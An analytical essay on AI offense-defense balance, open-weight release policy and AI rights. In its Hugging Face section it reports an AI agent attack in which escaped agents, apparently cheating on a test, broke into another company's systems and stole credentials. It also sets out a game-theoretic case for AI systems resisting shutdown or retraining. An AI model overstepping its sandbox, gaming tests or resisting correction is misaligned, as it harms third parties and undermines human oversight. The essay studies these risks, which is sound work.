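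The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about today's models, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might gain more from advice because they already have the manual skills. Models have become much better at hacking since then, but skill with software may not carry over to biology. There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of models released in 2026. Newer evidence comes mostly from written tests and developers' own assessments, which can measure what a model knows but not whether a beginner could put it into practice.

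Some of the defenses Buterin favors avoid Amodei's problem because they work without anyone knowing which disease is coming. A good air filter removes a new virus as well as an old one, and stockpiled masks are useful on the first day. These defenses would make every attack less likely to succeed, whatever AI the attacker had. But fitting filters in the world's schools, offices and trains would take years, and someone has to pay for stockpiles in advance. Until these defenses are in place, people depend mostly on keeping dangerous help away from attackers, which a developer can do only while it controls its model.

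### Physical and political power

There is much less evidence about armies, police and politics. Militaries keep most of their tests secret, and nobody can rerun a war with AI on both sides. Drones in Ukraine show how hard it is to tell whether attackers or defenders gain. Cheap drones have destroyed tanks that cost many times as much, which seems to favor attackers. But they have also made it very dangerous for either army to cross open ground, which helps defenders.

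*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives a reason to doubt that outcomes get steadily worse as attack gets easier. It models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense is strong, because they can keep the peace without spending much on weapons. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they spend heavily on weapons and any wars they fight are large. When attack has a very big advantage, wars are likely but shorter and less destructive. Shorter wars are not much safer, though, if a quick victory lets the winner rule forever, as a decisive strategic advantage would.

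Cyberattacks are one way for AI to cause physical damage. Help Net Security reports that in a test on a mock power plant, a model with very little information found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the plant's safety equipment. Operators of a real plant can't always shut it down to install a repair, so repairs may be delayed longer there than in open-source software.

Equal access to AI may do little to equalize political power. LeCun expects each voter's assistant to filter out hostile propaganda, which could work against a foreign government that can only send messages. But a citizen's own government also has police, prisons and control over the electricity supply. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. If AI systems replace those people, a ruler faces less resistance, while a protester with an equally capable assistant gains only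 better advice. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be.

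## Test the argument that good AI systems will stop bad ones

When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, they argued that many AI systems would keep the occasional bad one in check. Yann LeCun has since compared the good systems to police. But besides strength and numbers, police need to notice a crime, find out who did it, have the right to intervene and arrive in time.

### What Musk, Altman and LeCun have said

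When the journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman about their new laboratory, OpenAI, Musk said that some people wanted many AIs and others a small number, and that he and Altman thought "probably many is good". Levy asked whether a "Dr. Evil" could use OpenAI's technology too. Altman replied that humanity can contain its bad members because most people are good, and he expected "many, many AIs" to stop bad actors in the same way. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

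According to an account quoted in Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023), the founders discussed over dinner whether a few systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and concluded that competing systems would check one another. Musk told Levy that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Altman's comparison with human society depends on two conditions. Most people are good, and a criminal is not a thousand times stronger than his neighbors, so they can contain him. OpenAI's founders hoped to secure the second condition by making AI widely available.

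LeCun's version makes a stronger assumption, that the good systems will be smarter than the bad ones. He told TIME in January 2024 that if somebody built a badly behaved AI, there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", as police and armies do. He also wanted society to open the technology up as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and the bad guys would always trail behind. These aims conflict. If everyone can download the best model on the same day, the good side's lead has to come from more computing power, better-trained staff or a head start before release.

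In 2026, LeCun has defended the assumptions behind the police comparison more than the comparison itself. He said at a press event in Seoul that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He gave part of his reasoning in a speech at the United Nations (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). LeCun thinks AI can improve itself in programming and mathematics, because a computer can check whether a program or a proof is correct, but hardly at all in other fields.

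He may be right that this limits how fast AI can get better at running a factory. But programming is also the skill that matters most in a cyberattack, so his exception covers the field where good systems would first have to fight bad ones.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered Musk and Altman within the month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines that people in the 1920s worry that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from Model T parts and send the instructions to every household. If the builder makes a mistake, the bomb blows up the whole hemisphere. This prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

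In the story, having your own bomb doesn't protect you from a careless neighbor. Alexander thinks AI could be similar if two things are true. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it within weeks. His example is a system that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics by February 1. The second is that powerful AI is hard to control. He points out that even Google Maps, after years of work and testing by millions of users, sometimes sends drivers towards a cliff. Google can fix errors in its maps, but a system more capable than its makers might resist being fixed.

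He then replaces Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time. If Dr. Good publishes his work while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on. So the most careless person decides when the first superhuman AI starts, and after a hard takeoff no comparable systems would exist to police it.

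Alexander relies on a hard takeoff, in which the first superhuman system would be stronger than all its possible opponents, and never argues separately that attacking is easier than defending. Without a hard takeoff, he simply assumes in his bomb story that one bad system can do irreparable harm while many good ones are running, which Altman denies.

He also doubts that people need many AIs to prevent a monopoly. If progress is slow, he expects the government to notice and step in when somebody becomes, say, a quarter as powerful as it is. The government would fail only if progress were so fast that a system could defeat the army before anyone responded. In that case, he thinks giving everybody the research wouldn't help, because Dr. Evil would get it too.

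That argument has two gaps. The government may be the one that gains too much power, which is Naam's worry. Progress may also be too fast for legislators to keep up with but slow enough for competitors to do so. If capability doubles every four months and a law takes two years, a company could become 64 times as capable before the law applied, while a rival seven weeks behind would still have nearly as good a system. Good AI systems would be most useful as a check at these intermediate speeds, and progress so far has been closer to them than to a hard takeoff.

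In a message quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results. Sutskever kept Musk and Altman's goal but gave up much of their method, because customers who rent a company's AI can't easily use it against that company.

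The computer scientist Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, responded to Alexander that the first human-level AI would require large-scale computing resources. If he is right, Dr. Amoral needs a huge data center as well as the plans. That is some protection against a lone careless person, but most of the good people couldn't run the system either, so the policing would fall to a few large companies and governments.

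### Five things a defender has to do

To stop a bad AI system, a defender has to detect the attack, identify who is responsible, get the authority to respond, act in time and repair the damage. Each step requires something different of the defending AI and its users.

| Step | Alignment | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | It reports what it finds, even about another AI | It notices before the harm is permanent | It can see the records of the system under attack |
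| Attribute | It does not blame an innocent rival | It identifies the source before the attacker moves or copies itself | It can get evidence from other owners' computers |
| Get authority | It stays within the permission people give it | Permission comes while it is still useful | Its owner has a legal right to act, or the backing of someone who does |
| Act in time | It stops the attacker without keeping the attacker's resources | It finishes before the attacker reaches its goal | It has enough copies, chips or physical control to win |
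| Repair | It leaves no secret access for itself | It restores services before people suffer from losing them | It has backups, money and damage that can be undone |

If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five succeed only 59% of the time. But a defender can sometimes skip a step. For example, a company that only wants intruders out of its own computers does not need to know who sent them.

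Attribution matters much more if good systems are supposed to go after bad ones. Suppose one system in a thousand is dangerous, and an AI investigator identifies 95% of the dangerous systems but also accuses 1% of the harmless ones. It will accuse about ten harmless systems for each dangerous one it catches. If the good systems attack every system it accuses, most of their targets will be harmless, and the owners of those targets may strike back.

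People therefore need somebody who can decide when an attack on a suspect is justified. When TIME interviewed LeCun, the interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own extremely powerful weapons although the police have a legal monopoly on force. This is a fair answer to the claim that police must be the only people with weapons. But American police can also call for reinforcements that no gun owner could defeat, and courts decide whether they had the right to use force. An AI company that sends its system against another company's data center has neither advantage, and if the other company is in a hostile country, the attack may look like an act of war.

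Giving one authority the job would solve the legal problem but could create a dominant system. A police force able to overpower every AI on Earth fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Democracies manage a smaller version of this problem by dividing control of the police among elected governments, courts and local forces. Similar arrangements might work for AI, but then safety would depend on those institutions as well as the number of systems.

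Human approval also takes time. Suppose that without AI a company needs 24 hours to detect an intrusion, 72 to investigate it, 24 to get managers' approval and 12 to act, for a total of 132 hours. If AI cuts detection to one hour, investigation to three and action to two, but approval still takes 24, the total falls to 30 hours. The company could respond in six hours by letting its AI act without approval, but it would be trusting the AI not to shut down the wrong machines or exceed its orders. That trust matters more when the defending AI is stronger or faster, because people have less chance to correct it.

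The police comparison is least helpful for harm that cannot be repaired. Police usually arrive after the crime, which society can tolerate because one burglar does limited damage and courts can punish him to deter others. Responding afterward and threatening punishment do not help much against a system that can kill millions in one attempt and does not care about being punished.

### The attack on Hugging Face

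The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is a real case we can use to test these steps. The attackers had the advantage in numbers, since hundreds of agents cooperated. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes a later reconstruction by the company, which recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between July 9 and July 13, or roughly 160 an hour, day and night. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

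Hugging Face detected the attack, but probably late. The company explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise in its security data, and that several of these warnings together revealed the intrusion. It published the disclosure on Thursday, July 16, and wrote that it had detected the attack "earlier this week". The agents had been active over the weekend, and the last action in the reconstruction was on Monday. The alarm therefore probably came near the end of the attack, after the agents had collected credentials (passwords and digital keys to other systems). Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been too slow.

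When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which model had driven the agents. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI gave its account on July 21, five days after the disclosure and eight days after the last recorded action. Willison writes that OpenAI made the connection after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. Even if Hugging Face had had AI systems able to stop other AI systems in mid-July, it would not have known which one to target.

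Hugging Face could still defend itself, because it needed nobody's permission to change its own systems. It fixed the weakness that had let the agents in, removed them from the affected machines, rebuilt those machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But it did not control the best tools for the investigation. Its staff first sent the attack records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from a criminal preparing one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face estimated that the AI did in hours what usually takes days.

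Accounts differ on what else GLM-5.2 did. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used it to detect the attack, and said the company turned to Chinese AI to "fend off" the attackers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) said AI helped detect the intrusion and later reconstruct it. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* said Hugging Face's own triage system detected the attack, and the company then analyzed it with AI agents.

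The disclosure supports Axios and SC Media. Hugging Face credited GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis, which began after the company's alarm system had flagged the intrusion. It listed removing the attackers and repairing the machines separately, and credited no model with that work. GLM-5.2 may still have helped indirectly, because the analysis showed which credentials the agents had touched and which of their actions were decoys. People can use that information to decide what to replace.

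### What the case is evidence for

Hugging Face recovered using GLM-5.2, a weaker model than the attackers had. GLM-5.2 finished well behind the leading American models in the government hacking tests, and the attackers were mostly copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. But reading records is easier than breaking into a network, and Hugging Face owned the machines, could change who had access to them and had a record of what had happened. A defender with these advantages can manage with a weaker model, so LeCun's argument may not require the good AIs to be smarter than the bad ones.

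Access mattered more than capability in this case. Hugging Face could reach better models than GLM-5.2, but their owners' safeguards stopped it from using them for this work. The agents had no such restriction. Hugging Face recommends that, before an attack begins, defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves. Running it themselves also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive records on their own computers. The company added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Providers could also solve part of the problem by verifying legitimate defenders in advance, as OpenAI now does with Daybreak.

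However, these agents were probably easier to defend against than a system seeking lasting control would be. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's inference that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on a test. The company supports this by reporting no tampering with the public models and datasets that other people download from it. A system that wanted lasting control would have had strong reasons to alter them, because many companies build products on them. It would also have had reasons to destroy evidence such as the agents' logs, without which Hugging Face could not have reconstructed the attack in such detail.

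People also directed the defense. Staff worked around the clock, and the company brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to the police. So the case is good evidence that people with AI tools can recover from an AI attack on their computers, but weak evidence that AI systems would police one another if events moved too fast for people to follow. Most of the damage was also reversible. A company can replace a password in minutes, though it can't take back a private dataset that somebody has copied.

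The evidence also has a selection problem, since people can study only the attacks that somebody notices. We know about this attack because Hugging Face's alarm worked. An attack that got past every alarm would be missing from the evidence, so successful defenses would look more common than they are.

LeCun draws a different lesson. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the attack was "totally preventable". He thinks the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames OpenAI's leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. His claim about the agents is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that they recognized the attack as outside their task. He is probably right about the sandboxes, since better isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face.

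But if the remedy is for every developer to contain its own systems, safety depends on each developer's care, not on good AIs stopping bad ones. The attackers came from one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, which Musk and Altman had founded on the idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. If twenty laboratories each had a 5% chance per year of letting agents escape, the chance of at least one escape in a year would be 64%. With many developers, other people will therefore face escapes fairly often, and they can cope only if they have usable defenses when the agents arrive.

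## Test the argument that open-weight models make everyone safer

Hugging Face could use AI to study the July 2026 attack because it could download a capable model and run it on its own computers. Eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging US policymakers not to prohibit such models. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by August 3. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison says Microsoft organized the effort and reads it as an attempt to prevent government limits on open weights.

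### Four claims in one letter

The signatories make four claims about safety. They say defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. They say many researchers and developers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, whereas a closed model may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They call a few closed models single points of failure. And they expect open weights to spread the benefits and control of AI more widely. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, an open model might help every hospital defend its computers and still leave most power with the companies that own the chips.

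Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips. Microsoft and Amazon, which also signed, rent out the computers that run models. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones could cut its margins as it prepares to go public. But money does not predict every position. Google and OpenAI signed although most of their models are closed. About three weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

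### What defenders gain

The claim about defenders has the best evidence. GLM-5.2 did work for Hugging Face that leading commercial models refused to do. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) also reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, separately found GLM-5.2 about as good as the leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. These were benchmark tests, but they covered jobs that defenders do.

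Attackers get the same model, though. The signatories assume that attackers already use advanced AI. That is probably true of a government's hackers, who can build, buy or steal a good model, but less true of a small criminal gang. Publishing the weights therefore mainly strengthens small attackers and small defenders. Suppose attackers would succeed 100 times a year without the release, and the release lets them make 50% more attempts. Defenders are better off only if the model lets them stop more than a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A company with its own security staff might manage that, but volunteers who need years to clear their backlog of repairs might not.

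Amodei replied to the letter three days later in a post on Anthropic's website. He agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where defense takes years. He wants safety tests before release to settle the matter, and would require them for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

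### Inspection and updates

The claim about inspection repeats LeCun's comparison with open-source software, and it is partly right. Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, including some of AISI's own work, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Finding a flaw in an open model may also help researchers look for it in closed ones, since models from different developers share many mistakes.

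The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. Once maintainers fix a program, nearly every user wants the new version. With AI models, the worrying users are those who want the flaw. If researchers discover that a model gives good advice on making weapons, its developer can publish a safer version, but a terrorist can keep using the old one.

The lack of updates also has an advantage. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused so much damage in 2024 because it reached millions of computers at once. Nobody can push an update to a model that a hospital has downloaded, so the developer cannot break or discontinue it, and the hospital can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt.

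The hospital would still be exposed to flaws in the model itself, and if most hospitals chose the same cheap model, one flaw could affect them all. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) advises developers to keep a second model ready and not to default to the cheapest one. He is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. Following his advice would give customers the protection the letter promises, but it costs extra, and many will not do it.

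### Weights that nobody can recall

The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, says that a version without refusals exists for every open-weight model. A developer's tests of whether its model refuses harmful requests therefore reveal little about what a criminal's modified copy will do.

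SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks relevant to both medicine and weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it refused none of the tasks. The hacking comparison with Claude is incomplete because Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark.

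The short lag in ability is a more important finding than the missing refusals, because a user could remove refusals from an open model anyway. The missing refusals are also the reason GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face.

The US government's testing center, CAISI, got more mixed results. It found that GLM-5.2 would help build exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but seemed to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models.

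Krikorian replies that closed models offer less control than their makers suggest. A company can revoke access only for its own customers, and he says the people Amodei fears were never customers. But some apparently were, since CBS News reports that Anthropic revealed in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic was able to ban and report the accounts because Claude runs on computers it oversees.

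However, a user banned from a closed model can switch to an open one if it is good enough. Keeping the best model closed therefore delays misuse by roughly the time open models take to catch up, unless their developers also withhold their best models.

### Whether open weights spread power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a different argument in a July 2024 essay on open-source AI. He said that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors who have less. Meta was releasing its Llama models openly at the time, which cost it less than it would cost a company that sells access to its models, because Meta makes its money from advertising.

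Zuckerberg's argument fits awkwardly with the claim that open weights spread power, because it depends on a large owner remaining much stronger than a small one after both have downloaded the same file. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom had already argued that if everybody shares the same algorithms, computing power and data determine who leads. Influence over the future would then follow existing wealth and political power more closely. Some people may prefer that to dominance by whichever small group happens to make a breakthrough, but power would still be unequal.

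Power can be roughly measured as capability multiplied by chips. Suppose a leading company has a million chips and a model with capability 2, while a small country has a thousand chips and a home-made model with capability 0.1. The company is 20,000 times as powerful. If the country downloads an open model with capability 1, the ratio falls to 2,000. The country is much better off, because it can now run its schools and tax office on a decent model, but it still cannot resist the company.

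Many people could not run the best open models on their own computers. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some fit on a personal device while others need specialized hardware. Krikorian gives the size of Moonshot's latest Kimi model as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, almost 90 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Most users would have to rent computers from a cloud company, which could close their accounts. They would still be better off than customers of a closed model, because they could take the same model to another host. But if a few cloud companies own most of the chips, they become the points of failure. The signatories themselves ask the government to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers.

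Chips matter much less for harm that requires little computing. If one run of a model can give a terrorist the advice he needs, a government with a million times as many chips gains little from them unless it already knows where to look. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore strongest for contests that depend on volume, such as filtering junk mail or searching code for flaws, and weakest for attacks in which a single success kills many people. Open weights do little to counterbalance the largest chip owners, but may do a lot to spread the ability to carry out such attacks.

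Restricting open weights also concentrates power. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* considers the consequences of restriction for innovation and liberty a greater risk than the security threat. The institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that top-down control would let a government interfere with people's access to information. Similar worries lead Naam to favor many systems. These worries do not depend on open models matching those of the biggest companies, since a citizen with a modest model on her own laptop can still ask it questions that her government doesn't want her to ask.

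### What openness does to a race

Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of AI. His main concern is that openness makes the race between developers closer. Suppose a laboratory has built a powerful system and needs six months to make it controllable. If it leads by a year, it can finish that work and still be ahead. If its nearest rival is four months behind, it will finish two months behind that rival, which may not have done the same work. Some safety measures might also make a system slower, which only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept.

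He also doubts that the many AI systems produced through openness would keep one another in check, because laboratories that share code and algorithms may build systems with the same control flaw. He suggests that if variety did help, a single developer might do better by building several systems and balancing their strength, though those systems might also be more alike. He thinks the net effect of openness on variety is ambiguous.

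Bostrom used "openness" to mean promptly publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas, which covers more than weights. Someone who downloads weights can use and adapt a finished model, but doesn't learn from them how to build the next one. Scott Alexander made this point in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He had objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anybody become a leading laboratory. Bostrom's argument about racing is therefore a stronger objection to publishing training methods than to publishing weights, although followers can still train a released model further.

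### What a dangerous release might cost

A rough estimate from 2025 is that about 100,000 people a year would die, in expectation, if developers openly released the weights of models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science education make and use biological weapons. In most years hardly anyone would die, but there would be a small chance of millions of deaths.

The calculation starts from COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, and assumes that open release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the figure of 100,000 requires about 0.33 points, or some worse pandemics. The calculation also assumes that companies would otherwise keep models' ability to help someone start a pandemic behind effective safeguards. The result depends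 heavily on how many reasonably competent people want to start one, which nobody knows. It also depends on the models having this ability, and the 2026 trial found no visible benefit to beginners from models released in mid-2025.

The estimate's author thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh these deaths. Open weights help safety researchers outside the companies and make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might reduce the risk of AI taking over. The author puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from AI at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Five years of open release would cause 500,000 deaths in expectation, so it would save as many lives as it takes if it reduced those 1.6 billion deaths by only 0.03%.

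The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on whether open weights reduce or increase the risk of a takeover, and nobody has measured that. They could increase it by helping more people build powerful systems. For a reader who expects AI to kill 1% of humanity, open weights would need to cut takeover risk by about 0.6% to break even. The author concludes that open release would probably become harmful once models could substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times faster, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. The case for open models would also weaken if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed ones.

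### Alexander's reasons for not seeking a ban

In 2026 Alexander calls himself neutral on open weights, though his 2015 essay might suggest that he wants to ban them. He expects open-weight AI to prove unsustainable eventually, and would rather wait for that to become clear than spend political capital on banning it now.

He thinks the lag offers some protection against takeover. If the leading closed systems are aligned, they will have about six months to warn people and prepare before open models catch up. If they are not aligned, banning open models would not solve the main problem.

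His argument about criminals relies on how governments respond to disasters. He thinks they rarely pay to prevent them but react strongly after the first small one. Hackers with open models might do billions of dollars of damage before the government acted. He expects the same pattern with biological weapons, because AI would make an attack twice as deadly before it made one a thousand times as deadly. If somebody killed two people with an AI-assisted anthrax campaign, he predicts, officials would panic and ban everything. A misaligned superintelligence would give no such warning, so he would save political capital for that risk. He also values the independence that open weights protect, which he describes as the difference between being free yeomen and corporate serfs.

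Alexander admits that attacks might be so rare, and progress so fast, that the small disaster never happens. Going from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the warning has three years to happen. With one attempt every two years on average, there is a 78% chance of at least one attempt in that time. If each doubling takes a month, the chance is only 31%. He expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, which would raise these chances.

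The warning would also come late, since a ban cannot recall weights that people already have. An attacker who needed a year to prepare might strike with a year-old model. With danger doubling every four months, the best models that others had downloaded by then could be eight times as dangerous as his. Alexander's approach suits hacking, where societies can absorb the damage from an attack. It is riskier in biology, where the attack that serves as a warning might cause a pandemic.

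### Deciding about one model

Amodei says neither he nor Anthropic has ever called for a ban on open-weight models, and the signatories accept that some risks are real. It is therefore sensible to decide model by model whether to release the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release in tiers that depend on demonstrated safety, and finds no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. DeepSeek published its own rules in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), they cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area, which makes sense because a model can be more advanced in one area than in others. For example, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from December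 2025, but similar in hacking ability to one from February 2026.

A developer should first measure the model's dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed. DeepSeek requires this for models it may release openly, because people who download them can run them without its website's protections. A thorough test would also retrain the model on relevant material, as a determined user might. If the model still cannot help with anything dangerous, it is safe enough to publish, and the developer can skip the remaining steps.

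If the model does have dangerous capabilities, the developer should compare it with what people can already get. DeepSeek has three levels, which IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out:

- A model weaker than the strongest open-weight model may go out with open weights.
- A model at least as strong as that one, but short of the global frontier, needs an analysis against the company's red lines, strict measures to reduce risk and explicit approval. DeepSeek must also test it without safeguards and consider a staged release.
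- A model at or beyond the global frontier stays closed unless DeepSeek can document a sufficient safety margin.

Comparing a model with others measures the harm that one more release would add, but it can miss a gradual build-up. If ten successive releases each raise the risk of a successful attack by 10%, each increase looks small, but together they multiply the risk by 2.6. A fixed limit, such as DeepSeek's red lines, is therefore also necessary. DeepSeek records its safety margins internally, so outsiders have to trust its judgment.

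The developer should then estimate how much defenders would gain, and how soon. A model that finds software flaws might help hospitals within weeks. One that helps with engineered viruses may not benefit defenders until vaccine factories and air filters are in place. The gain also depends on whether defenders could get the same help without the weights. A security firm that already has a comparable closed model gains less from an open one than a volunteer whom every provider has turned away.

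After these steps the developer has four main choices.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone can use, study and adapt the model, and no company can take it away | Nobody can reverse the decision |
| Staged release | Defenders get time to prepare, and the developer can watch for misuse before deciding | A delay helps only against harm that people can prevent during it |
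| Defender-only access | Defenders get most of the benefit before attackers do | Somebody has to choose the defenders, and may overlook small or foreign ones |
| Closed hosting | The developer can monitor use, improve safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model | Users depend on the developer, whose safeguards may block legitimate work |

Full release suits models that add little to what criminals already have, while a staged release is better for a model whose main danger is hacking. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen its controls, but downloaders could remove some of them. The delay was also short, since maintainers take about two weeks to repair one serious flaw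 and users need longer to install the repair. Delaying the weights for two or three months while defenders use the hosted model would do more good.

Defender-only access makes most sense when defenders could use the model quickly but a few attackers could do great damage with it. Closed hosting is better when defenders would gain little or need years to benefit, as with much of biology. A developer can also change the model. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capabilities. Leaving virology papers out of the training data might help, though a determined user could restore some of that knowledge.

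A developer that is unsure whether to publish a model's weights has a reason to wait, because it can publish them later but can't take them back once they are out. Waiting has drawbacks too, since defenders go without the model and its owner keeps more power.

One careful developer cannot control the outcome if others release similar models. If six developers could each publish a dangerous model and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, there is a 53% chance that all six will. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, which means persuading the Chinese government to take part. He thinks it might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too.

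## Test the argument that contract and property rights would prevent conflict with AI systems

The law might give a misaligned AI system a reason not to attack, whereas policing is meant to stop it once it attacks, and limits on open weights are meant to keep dangerous tools away from attackers. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who co-wrote *The polarity problem*, propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious, because their aim is to protect people. They point out that corporations, which are not human and have goals of their own, already have these rights.

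The proposal concerns AI systems of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which can't be sure of winning a war against humanity. Weaker systems don't need an incentive to behave, because people can switch them off. Salib and Goldstein think that if a system could win with little loss to itself, humans would die whether or not it had rights.

### Why each side would strike first

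Under present law, an AI system is property. If its goals overlap by 40% with those of the company that owns it, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company gains by switching it off or retraining it. Either would stop the system from reaching its goals, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the government would take the company's side, which gives the system a reason to disable them too. The company benefits from the shutdown while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

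Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AI systems as a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". A human attack means shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs in the game are arbitrary numbers, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI systems alone |
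|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems leave humans alone** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. They do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

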